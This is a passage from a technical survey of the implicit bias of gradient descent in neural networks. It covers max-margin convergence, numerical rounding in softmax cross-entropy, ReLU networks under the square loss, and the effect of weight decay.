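Scaled so that both examples have $z = 1$, the first unit has input weights $(0, 2)$ and output weight 2, for a squared norm of 8. The inputs point in nearly opposite directions, so a unit that responds to both can use only their small shared component. Two units that each handle one input need a squared norm of only 3.9, so the margin is 0.125 when 0.26 is possible. The point is not a local optimum, because switching the second unit on slightly and tilting the first slightly lowers the norm.

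With Gaussian starting weights, this bad start happens in about 0.6% of runs. Moving the inputs closer to exactly opposite directions can make the shortfall in margin arbitrarily large, but it also makes the bad start rarer, because fewer weight vectors are active on both inputs. A wide network would almost always contain units that start active on just one of the two inputs. So the example disproves a general guarantee, but it is weak evidence that training usually ends at a poor KKT point.

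Vardi and colleagues also found conditions under which the limit is better than a bare KKT point:

| Network | What the limiting direction must be |
|---|---|
| Fully connected linear, any depth | Global optimum |
| Two-layer linear, no shared weights, no hidden unit with zero weights in the limit | Global optimum |
| Two-layer ReLU, no shared weights, every hidden unit with non-zero input on every example | Local optimum, possibly not global |
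| Two-layer ReLU in general | Possibly not even a local optimum |
| Diagonal with three or more layers | Possibly not even a local optimum |

Their results also qualify the claim that two-layer diagonal networks reach the $\ell_1$ max-margin solution under the exponential loss. The claim holds when every weight starts away from zero. A feature whose weights start at exactly zero stays at zero, so the limit can miss the max-margin solution.

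For one kind of data, theory can determine which KKT point training reaches. *Gradient Descent on Two-layer Nets* (2021) studies networks of leaky ReLUs, which multiply negative numbers by a small slope $a$ instead of replacing them with zero. The data are linearly separable and symmetric, meaning that for every input $x$ the set also contains $-x$ with the opposite label. With two hidden units, the paper identifies just three KKT directions. In one, both units contribute to the output and together compute a linear classifier. In the other two, only one unit contributes. If $\gamma_*$ is the margin of the best linear classifier, the two-unit solution has margin $\frac{1+a}{4}\gamma_*$ and the one-unit solutions have margin $\frac{a}{2}\gamma_*$. For $a = 0.1$, these margins are $0.275\gamma_*$ and $0.05\gamma_*$.

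Gradient flow reaches the shared solution, which has the largest margin of the three. However, a simple change to the data that breaks the symmetry can make gradient flow converge to a linear classifier whose margin is well below the largest the network could achieve.

### Rounding errors end the growth

All these results assume exact arithmetic. Lyu and Li could reach a loss of $10^{-882}$ only because they rewrote the loss computation to avoid numerical failure. In ordinary software, rounding makes cross-entropy exactly zero at finite weights.

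The cause is the sum inside the softmax, the function that turns scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by their total. After scaling, the correct class contributes 1 to that total and the wrong classes contribute $e^{-m}$, where $m$ is the gap between the correct score and the combined wrong scores. Once $e^{-m}$ is small enough, the computed total rounds to exactly 1. *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen, 2026) puts the cutoff at $m \approx 5.5$ in the 16-bit bf16 format, 16.6 in 32-bit arithmetic and 36.7 in 64-bit. The losses at these cutoffs are about 0.004, $6 \times 10^{-8}$ and $10^{-16}$. Many of the limits described for diagonal networks appear only at losses far below $10^{-16}$.

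Past the cutoff, the computed loss on the example and its gradient with respect to the correct score are both zero. The gradients with respect to the wrong scores stay positive, because computing them does not involve adding a small number to 1. Training therefore continues with a distorted gradient.

Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, showed that rounding error can determine whether a network generalises. They studied grooking, in which a network fits its training data early and generalises only much later. On addition modulo 113, with 40% of all pairs for training and no weight decay, a small network stayed at chance accuracy on the test pairs. With more training data, it began to generalise but stopped when rounding set in, which happened earlier in 32-bit arithmetic than in 64-bit. When they replaced the exponentials in the softmax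 with a function that grows only linearly, the network generalised without weight decay.

The replacement changes the loss as well as the rounding. With two classes and scores $f$ and $-f$, the new loss falls like $1/f^2$, and the max-margin theorems do not hold for such a power-law tail. The fix by Barron and colleagues is a cleaner test because it computes the same cross-entropy accurately. They trained a network with Adam, without weight decay, to compute $a^2 + b^2$ modulo 97. With the standard code, test accuracy rose to 61% and then dropped to 23% when the gaps reached the 32-bit cutoff. With the corrected code, it rose to 85% and the gaps kept growing.

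The drop happens because Adam divides each gradient by a running average of its past size. While all the examples are past the cutoff, the gradients nearly vanish and the average shrinks. When a few examples fall back below the cutoff, their gradients return to full size, and Adam divides them by a tiny number and takes a huge step. So rounding causes some of what happens late in training under cross-entropy, and theorems about gradient flow don't describe those effects.

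Prieto and colleagues also found that once training accuracy reaches 100%, the gradient points largely in the direction that scales up all the scores, which lowers the loss without changing any prediction. When they removed this component from each step, the network generalised with almost no delay. In terms of the proof above, most of the gradient went into increasing the norm, while the change in direction produced the generalisation.

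### Networks that are not homogeneous

Bias terms and skip connections break homogeneity, and the margin can then fall during training. Vardi and colleagues study $f(x) = vwx + ux$, with a skip connection $ux$, one training input $x = 1$ with label $+1$, and all three weights starting at 2. They measure the margin as the network's output after dividing the weights by their norm $\rho$, which gives $vw/\rho^2 + u/\rho$. Under the exponential loss, this margin falls from 0.91 toward 0.5.

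Cai, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks*, nevertheless extended the whole theorem to a broad class of such networks. They require the network to be nearly homogeneous, meaning that its deviation from exact homogeneity of order $M$ grows more slowly than $\|\theta\|^M$. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, satisfy this, and so do many smooth activation functions. The proof subtracts an allowance for the deviation from the smoothed margin:

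$$\frac{\log\frac{1}{N\mathcal L} - p_a(\|\theta\|)}{\|\theta\|^M},$$

where $\mathcal L$ is now the average loss and $p_a$ is a polynomial of degree below $M$. This modified margin never falls once the loss is below $e^{-p_a(\|\theta\|)}/N$. The norm then diverges and the direction converges, at the same rates as before.

The example of Vardi and colleagues meets these conditions from the start, with $M = 2$ and $p_a(\rho) = \rho$. The modified margin, $(vw + u - \rho)/\rho^2$, rises from 0.21 to 0.5 during training, while their margin falls from 0.91 to 0.5. The results are consistent because the two margins are different quantities. Theirs starts high because the skip connection adds a lot to the output when the weights are small, and this contribution becomes negligible as the weights grow. The limit is a KKT point of the max-margin problem for the part of the network that dominates at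 large weights, which here is $vwx$.

Training must still reach the required loss, which is a stricter condition than correct classification and becomes harder to meet as the deviation from homogeneity grows. Cai and colleagues prove that weights meeting this condition exist for any non-degenerate network of this kind that can separate the data. Their proof that gradient flow reaches such weights covers only a two-layer network with residual connections, starting from zero. They also extend the results to gradient descent with large steps, under further technical conditions.

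### Other optimisers maximise other margins

The Euclidean norm in the theorem comes from gradient descent, not from the loss. Gronich and Vardi (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks*, credit Tsilivis and colleagues with the general result that steepest descent in any norm leads a homogeneous network to KKT points of the max-margin problem in that norm. Gronich and Vardi extend this result to momentum. If the learning rate decays fast enough, the weights move so slowly that the running average of gradients is close to the current gradient, so the path approximates steepest descent.

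For Muon, the relevant size of a network is then the largest spectral norm among its weight matrices, the spectral norm being the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector. For Adam without the small constant in its denominator, it is the max norm, as in linear models. The result requires the network to be smooth as well as homogeneous, which excludes ReLU but allows squared ReLU. It also assumes that the weights converge in direction and that the limiting direction has a positive margin. Ji and Telgarsky proved this convergence only for gradient flow.

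Adam's constant changes the outcome here too. In theory it eventually dominates the shrinking gradients, and an earlier analysis of a momentum-free version that kept the constant found a preference for the Euclidean margin. Barron and colleagues estimate that, with the default constant of $10^{-8}$, this happens at a score gap of about $\log(10^8) \approx 18.4$. Standard cross-entropy in 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero slightly before that, at a gap of 16.6, so the analysis without the constant is probably more relevant to ordinary training.

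### The square loss behind a softmax

Rounding lets cross-entropy reach zero at finite weights, while the square loss can fail to reach zero at any finite weights. Whether finite weights can attain zero loss depends on the network as well as the loss. The clearest case is attention, the part of a transformer (the architecture behind large language models) that selects which earlier inputs to use. An attention head gives each earlier input a score, applies a softmax, and outputs the average of the inputs' contents weighted by the resulting probabilities. Finite scores never give one of several inputs a probability of exactly 1, so the head cannot put all its weight on a single input.

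Suppose a head must copy a vector $v_1$ and the only alternative is $v_2$. If the score of the right input exceeds the other by $m$, the head outputs $v_1$ with weight $1/(1 + e^{-m})$, and the square loss is

$$\frac{\|v_1 - v_2\|^2}{(1 + e^{m})^2} \;\approx\; \|v_1 - v_2\|^2\, e^{-2m} .$$

As a function of $m$, this is an exponential-type loss. A two-class linear classifier that minimises the squared error of its softmax probabilities instead of its raw scores also has a loss that falls like $e^{-2z}$, so the theorem of Soudry and colleagues applies and the weights diverge along the max-margin direction.

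With more alternatives, finite weights can sometimes reach zero loss. If the head must output 0 and the two wrong contents are $+1$ and $-1$, equal attention to all three inputs gives exactly 0, so the head fits the example without selecting the correct input.

Gonon, Cordonnier and Boumal (2026), in *Gaussian Match-and-Copy*, studied this question on a retrieval task. The context is a sequence of random Gaussian vectors, the query is a copy of one of them, and the model must output the vector that followed the copied one. In their simplified model, only the matrix $W$ that determines the scores is trained. They prove that, with high probability over the random data, no finite $W$ reaches zero square loss. This probability rises with the dimension of the vectors relative to the number of wrong candidates, presumably because errors in many different directions rarely cancel.

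On such data, they prove that $W$ converges in direction to the max-margin matrix, which is the smallest matrix that scores the right vector at least 1 above every wrong vector. The norm of $W$ grows like $\tfrac12 \log t$ times the norm of that matrix, where $t$ is the number of steps. The factor of one half matches the exponent $2m$ above, because a loss of $e^{-2m}$ makes $m$ grow like $\tfrac12 \log t$.

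The theorem assumes that the loss goes to zero, that the squared gradients have a finite sum, and that the interactions between wrong candidates, which arise under the square loss but not under cross-entropy, die out late in training. Gonon and colleagues checked these conditions on one representative run. In other settings, the cosine between $W$ and the max-margin matrix usually reached only 0.8 to 0.95 within their training budget, and they could not tell whether those runs were converging slowly or toward a different direction. Lyu and Li's theorem, by contrast, only requires the loss to fall below a threshold once.

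Diverging weights are also not enough for a max-margin result. In the two-by-two matrix completion example with the square loss, the missing entry $W_{11}$ goes to infinity from half of the random starts. But as $W_{11}$ grows, the loss can fall no faster than about $1/(2W_{11}^2)$, a power law, so the argument for exponential-type losses does not apply.

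## Shallow ReLU networks under the square loss

Under an exponential-type loss, any homogeneous network that reaches a small enough loss converges in direction to a KKT point of the max-margin problem. The analogous result for the square loss would be that gradient flow always ends at the zero-loss solution that minimizes some fixed function $R$ of the weights. For a linear model that starts from zero, $R$ is the Euclidean norm, and for a two-layer diagonal network it is $Q_\alpha$.

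Vardi and Shamir (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in ReLU Networks with the Square Loss*, considered a single ReLU unit, $f(x) = \max(0, w \cdot x)$, trained from zero. They proved that any function $R(w)$ that is always minimised, among zero-loss solutions, by the one training reaches must take the same value at every non-zero $w$, so it cannot favour one solution over another.

### A unit that switches off on one example

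Their example has three training inputs, $(3,-1,0)$, $(4,2,0)$ and $(0,g,g)$, with labels 16, 18 and 0, where $g \geq 0$ can vary. The first two labels force $w_1 = 5$ and $w_2 = -1$. On the third input the unit outputs $\max(0, g(w_2 + w_3))$, which is zero for any $w_3$ up to 1, so the zero-loss solutions form a half-line. The shortest of them is $(5,-1,0)$, with norm 5.10.

As long as $w \cdot x$ is not negative on any of the three inputs, the unit behaves like a linear model. (At exactly zero, Vardi and Shamir set the slope of the ReLU to 1, because otherwise the weights would never leave zero.) Gradient flow on half the sum of squared errors then gives

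$$\frac{dw_1}{dt} = 120 - 25w_1 - 5w_2, \qquad \frac{dw_2}{dt} = 20 - 5w_1 - 5w_2 - g^2(w_2 + w_3), \qquad \frac{dw_3}{dt} = -g^2(w_2 + w_3).$$

The second weight has to end at $-1$, but it starts by rising, because the second input pushes it up harder than the first pushes it down. This makes the output on the third input positive. Its label is 0, so the error on that input pushes $w_2$ and $w_3$ down. Meanwhile $w_1$ approaches 5, and $w_2$ turns round and falls. Once $w_2 + w_3$ reaches zero, the unit is inactive on the third input, which no longer contributes to the gradient. The other two inputs have a zero in the third coordinate, so $w_3$ stays where it is for the rest of training. For $g = 1$ the path is:

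| Time | Weights | $w_2 + w_3$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| 0.054 | (3.51, 0.41, −0.02) | 0.39 |
| 0.17 | (4.70, 0.04, −0.04) | 0 |
| End of training | (5, −1, −0.04) | −1.04 |

The final third weight is 0 for $g = 0$, about $-0.04$ for $g = 1$, $-0.11$ for $g = 2$ and $-0.21$ for $g = 5$, and it levels off near $-0.23$ as $g$ grows further.

As in a linear model, the final weights are a combination of the training inputs. The minimum-norm solution gives the third input a coefficient of zero, because its output on that input is well inside the allowed range. Gradient flow gives it a small negative coefficient, left over from the first 0.17 units of time. Under an exponential-type loss, the growth of the weights would make this early contribution negligible, but under the square loss it remains.

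The effect in this example is small. Even for very large $g$, the norm of the solution exceeds the minimum by only about 0.1%, and its direction is off by less than 3°.

### How a small deviation rules out every function

Suppose training always selects the zero-loss weights that minimize some function $R$. The weights $(5,-1,s)$ with $s \leq 0$ have zero loss for every value of $g$. Training selects $(5,-1,0)$ when $g = 0$ and $(5,-1,-c)$, where $c \approx 0.04$, when $g = 1$. Both points must therefore minimize $R$ on this half-line, so $R$ has the same value at both, although the second has a larger Euclidean norm.

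Two symmetries extend this to other vectors. Rotating all the inputs rotates the whole training path, and multiplying all the labels by a positive number multiplies the path by that number. So adding any perpendicular vector of length $c\|w\|/\sqrt{26}$ to any non-zero vector $w$ does not change $R$.

Such steps can take two nearby vectors of the same length to a common point, so $R$ is the same for both. Chains of nearby vectors connect all vectors of a given length, so $R$ can depend only on length. Each step also multiplies the vector's length by $\sqrt{1 + c^2/26}$, so $R$ takes the same value at infinitely many increasing lengths.

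We still need to rule out changes in $R$ between those lengths. On the half-line from $w$ in the direction of the step, $R$ is smallest at $w$. This half-line contains vectors of every length above $\|w\|$, so $R$ never decreases as the length grows. Since $R$ also keeps returning to the same value, it is constant.

The size of $c$ hardly matters to the proof. With the value of $c$ for $g = 5$, a vector's length doubles in about 800 steps. The result also holds in more than three dimensions, since one can pad the inputs with zeros.

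Vardi and Shamir's result is stronger than Razin and Cohen's for matrix completion. It rules out every function of the weights as a description of the implicit bias, not only norms, and it holds in a case where training converges to a finite solution, whereas Razin and Cohen's result relies on weights that go to infinity.

Their theorem leaves two possibilities open. $R$ could depend on the training data as well as on the weights, but the dependence would have to be simple. Otherwise one could define $R$ as 0 at the point that training reaches and 1 everywhere else, which explains nothing. The second possibility is that $R$ predicts the solution only approximately.

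### What still holds for ReLU units

The impossibility result depends on the flat part of the ReLU. For a strictly increasing activation function $\sigma$, Vardi and Shamir show that if gradient flow converges to zero loss, it ends at the zero-loss solution nearest to its starting point. Fitting a label $y_n$ then means solving the linear equation $w \cdot x_n = \sigma^{-1}(y_n)$. The gradient is still a linear combination of the inputs, so the argument for linear models still applies.

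A leaky ReLU is strictly increasing, so its solution can differ from that of a ReLU however small the leak is. In the example, a leaky unit has zero loss only at $(5,-1,1)$. If its slope for negative numbers is $a$, the unit never switches off completely on the third input, which moves the third weight toward 1 at a speed proportional to $a^2$. For $a = 0.01$ and $g = 1$, this takes time of order 10,000, whereas the ReLU unit crossed into its flat part at time 0.17 or so. A run of moderate length would therefore stop near the ReLU solution.

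For the ReLU itself, the Euclidean norm is a good approximate guide. Let $w_*$ be any zero-loss solution. The distance from the current weights to $w_*$ changes at the rate

$$\frac12 \frac{d}{dt}\|w - w_*\|^2 = -\sum_n \sigma'(w \cdot x_n)\,\big(\sigma(w \cdot x_n) - \sigma(w_* \cdot x_n)\big)\,(w \cdot x_n - w_* \cdot x_n).$$

Because $\sigma$ never decreases, the last two factors never have opposite signs, so the distance to $w_*$ cannot grow. If training starts from zero and ends at $w_\infty$ with zero loss, then $\|w_\infty - w_*\| \leq \|w_*\|$, so $\|w_\infty\| \leq 2\|w_*\|$, which means the solution is at most twice as long as the shortest one. Since a ReLU unit is a linear function followed by a fixed nonlinearity, a bound on the norm of its weight vector also leads to standard guarantees on test error.

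Let $f(x) = \sum_j v_j \max(0, w_j \cdot x)$ be a ReLU network with one hidden layer. Scaling a unit's incoming weights by a positive factor changes the output in the same way as scaling its outgoing weight, so gradient flow changes $\|w_j\|^2$ and $v_j^2$ at the same rate, and their difference stays exactly constant during training. Vardi and Shamir credit this result to Du and colleagues. If the initial weights are tiny, every unit ends up with incoming and outgoing weights of nearly equal norm.

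The difference stays constant under any loss that depends only on the network's outputs. As in the two-weight network of the previous section, an initial imbalance becomes negligible relative to the weights under an exponential-type loss but remains under the square loss.

For a network with one hidden unit, Vardi and Shamir argue that balance is the only preference that a function of the weights can express, so $R$ must again be constant among balanced weights. This result rests partly on simulations, in which they trained on the same three inputs with starting scales from 1 down to $10^{-5}$ until the loss fell below $10^{-15}$. For $g = 5$, the third component of the solution seemed to settle at a negative value as the scale shrank, and they assumed that it does. If so, no single function of the weights can explain a general preference of two-layer ReLU networks for small norms or sparse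 solutions under the square loss.

### Orthogonal inputs and the number of units

The third input in the example affects the solution because it overlaps with the other two. If all the inputs are perpendicular, only the error on an input changes a unit's response to that input. Training can then again select the minimum-norm solution, even in networks with many units.

When the inputs have length 1, a balanced unit that fits a group of labels of the same sign adds $\sqrt{\sum y_k^2}$ to half the squared norm of the network, where the sum runs over the group. For 100 labels equal to 1, a single unit adds 10, while 100 units that fit one label each add 100 in total. Merging units with the same sign always reduces the norm, so the minimum-norm network that fits the data has two active units, one for the positive labels and one for the negative labels.

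Boursier, Pillaud-Vivien and Flammarion (2022) proved in *Gradient flow dynamics of shallow ReLU networks for square loss* that gradient flow reaches such a solution as the scale of a balanced initialization shrinks to zero. While the weights are still tiny, the units turn toward a few directions. The units for one sign of label then grow and fit all the labels of that sign, and the units for the other sign do the same afterward.

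The proof requires that, at the start of training, at least one unit with a positive outgoing weight is active on every positively labelled input, and at least one with a negative outgoing weight is active on every negatively labelled input. A unit that is inactive on an input cannot become active on it later, because the error on that input does not affect the unit and, with perpendicular inputs, no other error can change its response to that input.

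At random initialization, a unit is active on each input with probability one half, independently across inputs. With 50 positive labels, a given unit meets the first condition with probability $2^{-51}$, so the network needs about $2 \times 10^{15}$ units before we can expect one to meet it.

This requirement comes from training itself, not just from the proof. *Favorability of Loss Landscape with Regularization Requires Both Large Overparametrization and Initialization* (Boursier, Bowditch and colleagues, 2025) shows that a network of $m$ units misses the minimum-norm solution with probability at least $1 - m\,2^{-n^*}$, where $n^*$ is the number of positive or negative labels, whichever is larger. With 100 examples split evenly and a million units, the chance of reaching the minimum is below one in a billion, whatever the scale of the initialization. The result is for training with a small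 explicit penalty on the squared norm, but its cause, the units' inability to pick up new examples, is also present without the penalty.

Fitting the data is far easier than fitting it with the smallest norm. Each example needs only one unit that is active on it and has the right sign, and a random unit meets both conditions with probability one quarter. With 50 units, the probability that at least one of 100 examples lacks such a unit is below 0.01%. Dana and colleagues proved that a width of order $\log n$ is enough to reach zero loss, according to *Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks on Orthogonal Data* (Town, Lewis and colleagues, 2026).

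Town and colleagues then worked out which solution a network of such moderate width finds from a tiny balanced start. It learns one unit at a time, as follows:

1. Each unit that is still tiny points toward the examples that it can fit and that no earlier unit has fitted. It grows exponentially, at a rate proportional to $\sqrt{\sum y_k^2}$ over those examples.
2. The first unit to reach visible size quickly fits all of them, and the loss drops.
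3. The remaining units turn toward what is left. They keep the growth they have already made, so the order in which they emerge depends on the whole history.

The loss hardly changes between drops. In a simulation with six units and 64 examples, the drops came at the times this procedure predicts without training the network.

The procedure also explains why the norm stays moderate. A random unit is active on about half of the remaining examples with its sign, so each new unit fits roughly half of what is left. With $n_+$ positive labels equal to 1, the units add about

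$$\sqrt{n_+/2} + \sqrt{n_+/4} + \sqrt{n_+/8} + \dots \approx 2.4\sqrt{n_+}$$

to half the squared norm, against a minimum of $\sqrt{n_+}$. The theorem of Town and colleagues has a constant of 5 in place of 2.4 and uses the largest label in absolute value, so it is within a constant factor of the minimum when the labels have similar sizes. It is an asymptotic result. The probability of failure shrinks like an exponential of the eighth root of the number of examples in the smaller class, and the eighth root of 25,000 is only about 3.5. The bound also does not show how the norm falls as the network gets wider, which Town and colleagues leave open.

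### When a small start does not give a small norm

When inputs are correlated, training from a small initialization can lead to a simple solution that does not have the smallest norm. Boursier, Bowditch and colleagues study inputs that lie close to a set of fixed directions, with labels that a single ReLU unit can produce. With high probability, a network of any width trained from a small enough initialization learns the same function as a single unit. They prove this for training with a very small norm penalty, and credit Chistikov and colleagues with the result for training without the penalty.

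That solution does not have the smallest norm. In a three-dimensional example, the fixed input directions are $(1,0,0)$, $(\frac89,-\frac49,\frac19)$ and $(\frac89,\frac49,\frac19)$, and the labels come from a unit with weights $(0.8, 0, 0.6)$, which has half squared norm 1. Reducing the unit's third weight to 0.44 and adding two small units, each responding to only one of the last two inputs, fits the same labels with a half squared norm of 0.991.

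Using three units instead of one reduces the norm by less than 1%. Whether the sparser solution does worse on test data depends on the task. Boursier and colleagues regard the sparsity as a benefit, and they are probably right when a single unit generates the labels.

### High-dimensional random inputs

Random high-dimensional inputs are almost orthogonal, which makes the two losses select the same classifier for linear models. *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent* studies how much of the result for orthogonal inputs still holds for ReLU units. It covers a single unit with a positive output weight and a pair of units with output weights of opposite sign, with gradient descent training only the incoming weights. The effective dimensions $d_2$ and $d_\infty$ must be larger than about $n^2$ and $n^{1.5}$, respectively.

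Let $\Lambda$ be the sum of the eigenvalues of the inputs' covariance matrix, which is also the typical squared length of an input. For a single unit and labels of comparable size, the distance between the solution that training finds and the minimum-norm solution is of order

$$\sqrt{n_-/\Lambda},$$

where $n_-$ is the number of negative labels. The paper proves matching upper and lower bounds. For a pair of units, the gap for the positive unit depends on $n_-$ and the gap for the negative unit on the number of positive labels, so at least one of them is never zero.

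The gap has the same cause as in the three-input example. A positive unit cannot output a negative value, so the best it can do on a negatively labelled example is output zero. If the unit is active on every example at the start, the first step of gradient descent pushes its pre-activation on the negatively labelled examples below zero, and it stays inactive on them. Their contribution to the weights therefore stays fixed at its value after that step, and the rest of training is linear regression on the positive examples. If all the labels are positive, no contribution is fixed this way and the unit reaches the minimum-norm solution exactly.

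The gap shrinks as the dimension grows, but so does the minimum-norm solution. With labels of $\pm 1$, that solution has length about $\sqrt{n_+/\Lambda}$ for a single unit. If the two labels are equally common and the step size is $1/(2\Lambda)$, the gap is about half that length in any dimension. The gap therefore becomes small in absolute terms but not relative to the solution's length. A much smaller step would reduce the gap, but the theorem requires a step size of at least a fixed fraction of $1/\Lambda$.

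The theorem also requires a small initialization in which every unit is active on every example, which is a strong condition for a random initialization. In the paper's simulations, a positively labelled example that began inactive stayed inactive, and training ended at a local minimum with a positive loss.

### Exponential-type losses on two-layer networks

On similar networks, exponential-type losses allow results that depend much less on the initialization. Boursier, Pillaud-Vivien and Flammarion point out that classification is easier to analyse because, once the network classifies every example correctly with a small enough loss, the general margin theorem applies and only the limit matters. Under the square loss, one has to analyse the whole training path.

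Chizat and Bach (2020), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Wide Two-layer Neural Networks*, studied the limit of infinitely many units, with both layers trained. They measure a function by its variation norm, the smallest total size of the units needed to build it. For ReLU networks, this norm equals, up to a constant factor, the smallest value of half the squared weight norm among networks that compute the function. They show that the classifier converges to the one with the largest margin for a given variation norm, which is a global optimum and not just a KKT point.

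Their theorem has three important conditions. The initial units must point in all directions, which a Gaussian initialization satisfies in the limit of infinite width. If all units start out identical, they stay identical, so the limit still depends partly on the initialization. Training must converge in direction, which the researchers could not prove in this setting. The activation function must be smooth, which allows the squared ReLU but not the ReLU. They have a partial result for the ReLU, under an assumption they consider too strong. The theorem gives no rate of convergence.

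The conditions for cross-entropy do not include the scale of the initialization. In one experiment, Chizat and Bach initialized a ReLU network with very large weights. The classifier first approached the max-margin solution of the kernel regime, then moved to the max-margin solution for the variation norm. For the square loss, however, the 2022 result for orthogonal inputs requires the initialization scale to tend to zero.

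When the inputs are orthogonal and the labels are $\pm 1$, the minimum-norm interpolator is also the max-margin solution, so both losses have the same target. The smallest-norm network that gives every example $z \geq 1$ again has one unit per class, and it gives every example exactly $z = 1$. The two solutions also coincide for linear models on orthogonal inputs. Both theorems rely on the initial units pointing in enough directions for training to reach this solution.

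For nearly orthogonal inputs, Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2022), in *Implicit Bias in Leaky ReLU Networks Trained on High-Dimensional Data*, removed the conditions on width and start. They train the first layer of a leaky ReLU network under the exponential or logistic loss and keep the outgoing weights fixed at two opposite values. For Gaussian inputs, a dimension somewhat above $n^2$ is enough. From any start, gradient flow then reaches zero loss, and the weights converge in direction to the global max-margin solution, which is unique. It has these properties:

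- Every training example has the same margin, so every example is a support vector.
- All units with a positive outgoing weight are identical, and so are all units with a negative one, which makes the weight matrix at most rank 2.
- The decision boundary is linear, even though the network could represent far more complicated ones.

Because all the margins are equal, this solution is also the smallest interpolator of the labels $\pm 1$, as in the linear case. The linear classifier it produces need not have the largest margin among linear classifiers, but with equally many units of each sign and a leak of $a = 0.1$, the theorem guarantees that its margin is at least 55% of the largest.

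The proof depends on the leak, which ensures that every example has some influence on every unit. Frei and colleagues conjecture that some of the properties, such as the linear boundary, can fail for the ReLU. Kou, Chen and Gu (2023) later proved in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Two-layer ReLU and Leaky ReLU Networks* that, for both activations, gradient descent on nearly orthogonal data gives all training examples the same normalised margin in the limit. They also show that the stable rank, a smooth version of rank that is barely affected by very small singular values, tends to 1 for the leaky ReLU but is only bounded by a constant for the ReLU.

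The network's preference for a linear boundary helps on two clusters with opposite labels, where such a boundary is optimal. It hurts if two clusters on opposite sides of the origin have label $+1$ and two more in a perpendicular direction have label $-1$, because every linear classifier is then wrong half the time. When the dimension is high enough, Frei and colleagues' theorem applies to noisy data of this second kind, so the network fits all its training examples but does no better than chance on new ones.

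Independence from the initialization is again a result about the limit of infinite training. For finite training, Frei and colleagues prove that the stable rank falls to a constant after one step of gradient descent, but only with a small random initialization and a smoothed leaky ReLU. They also trained a 512-unit ReLU network on CIFAR-10, a case their theory does not cover. With the standard initialization scale, the stable rank never fell below 74 in a million steps. With a scale 50 times smaller, it quickly dropped to 3.25. The two networks had essentially the same training and test accuracy.

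## Deep classifiers trained with weight decay

Without an explicit penalty, the starting weights leave a permanent mark on the solution under the square loss, and under exponential-type losses the mark can take astronomically long to fade. Most practitioners, however, train with weight decay and so minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) + \lambda \|\theta\|^2$$

with a small decay strength $\lambda > 0$. The penalty adds $-2\lambda\theta$ to gradient flow. In any direction where the loss has no slope, the weights therefore shrink like $e^{-2\lambda t}$, whatever the loss function.

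Take the linear model with inputs $(1,0,0)$ and $(2,1,0)$, both labelled $+1$, and start it at $(0,0,5)$ again, now with $\lambda = 0.001$.

- Under the square loss, the weights end at $(0.997, -0.993, 0)$ instead of $(1,-1,5)$. The output on the new input $(1,0,-2)$ turns positive at $t \approx 1{,}150$. Without decay it never did.
- Under the exponential loss, the weights end at $(4.69, 0.04, 0)$, half a degree from the max-margin direction. The angle falls to 6° at $t \approx 1{,}200$. Without decay this took until $t \approx 5 \times 10^{21}$.

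Decay also balances the layers of a deep network. In the two-weight network $f(x) = vwx$, started at $(3, 0.5)$ as before, the imbalance $v^2 - w^2$ shrinks like $e^{-4\lambda t}$ under either loss. For $\lambda = 0.001$ the margin is 0.499 by $t = 1{,}100$, compared with a final 0.11 for the square loss without decay.

The two losses still select different classifiers. In the linear example, training with the square loss ends close to the minimum-norm interpolator, while training with cross-entropy ends close to the max-margin solution.

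### The limit of weak decay

That outcome is general for the global minimiser, the weights with the lowest penalised loss of all. Under the square loss the proof takes two lines. Let $\theta_*$ be the minimum-norm interpolator and $\theta_\lambda$ the global minimiser at decay strength $\lambda$. Since $\theta_*$ has zero loss,

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta_\lambda) + \lambda\|\theta_\lambda\|^2 \;\leq\; \lambda \|\theta_*\|^2 .$$

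So the norm of $\theta_\lambda$ never exceeds that of $\theta_*$, and its loss is at most $\lambda\|\theta_*\|^2$, which goes to zero as $\lambda \to 0$. Any limit of $\theta_\lambda$ as $\lambda \to 0$ is therefore a minimum-norm interpolator. The argument works for any network that can fit the labels and whose outputs depend continuously on its weights.

Under an exponential-type loss there is no interpolator to compare with, and the norm of $\theta_\lambda$ grows without limit as $\lambda$ shrinks. Rosset, Zhu and Hastie, in *Margin Maximizing Loss Functions*, compared directions instead. Take two weight vectors of the same norm whose directions have margins $m_1 > m_2$, and let $s = \|\theta\|^L$ be the factor by which the norm scales the outputs. With $N$ examples and the exponential loss, the better direction has loss at most $N e^{-s m_1}$, and the worse one has loss at least $e^{-s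 m_2}$. The better direction wins once

$$s > \frac{\log N}{m_1 - m_2} .$$

As $\lambda$ goes to zero, $s$ passes this threshold for every direction whose margin is smaller than the best, which leaves only the max-margin direction. Rosset and colleagues proved this for linear models in 2003, and Wei, Lee and colleagues extended it to homogeneous networks of any depth and width in *Regularization Matters* (2018).

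The limit can be as hard to reach as the limits in training time. With 50,000 examples, the threshold guarantees that the maximum-margin direction beats one with a 10% smaller margin only once the outputs reach about 108, where the loss is about $10^{-47}$. This is a worst case, and in the small linear example a decay of 0.001 was small enough.

Rosset and colleagues' theorem requires the loss at $(1-\varepsilon)z$, divided by the loss at $z$, to go to infinity as $z$ grows. The loss $1/z$ fails this condition because the ratio is always $1/(1-\varepsilon)$, so weak decay does not correct the small margins that power-law tails can produce. The theorem also covers losses that reach zero at a finite $z$ and stay there, such as the squared hinge loss, $\max(0, 1-z)^2$. This loss equals the square loss up to $z = 1$ but does not penalize larger outputs. Removing that penalty is therefore enough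 to turn the minimum-norm interpolator into the max-margin solution.

### Global minimisers and what training reaches

For a linear model the penalised loss is convex, so gradient descent reaches its global minimiser, but for a deep network it may not. With three or more layers, for example, setting all the weights to zero gives a local minimum. Near zero the output of an $L$-layer network is of order $\|\theta\|^L$, so moving away from zero lowers the unpenalised loss by an amount of order $\|\theta\|^3$ at most, while the penalty rises by $\lambda\|\theta\|^2$. If the weights start too close to zero, gradient descent therefore shrinks them to zero.

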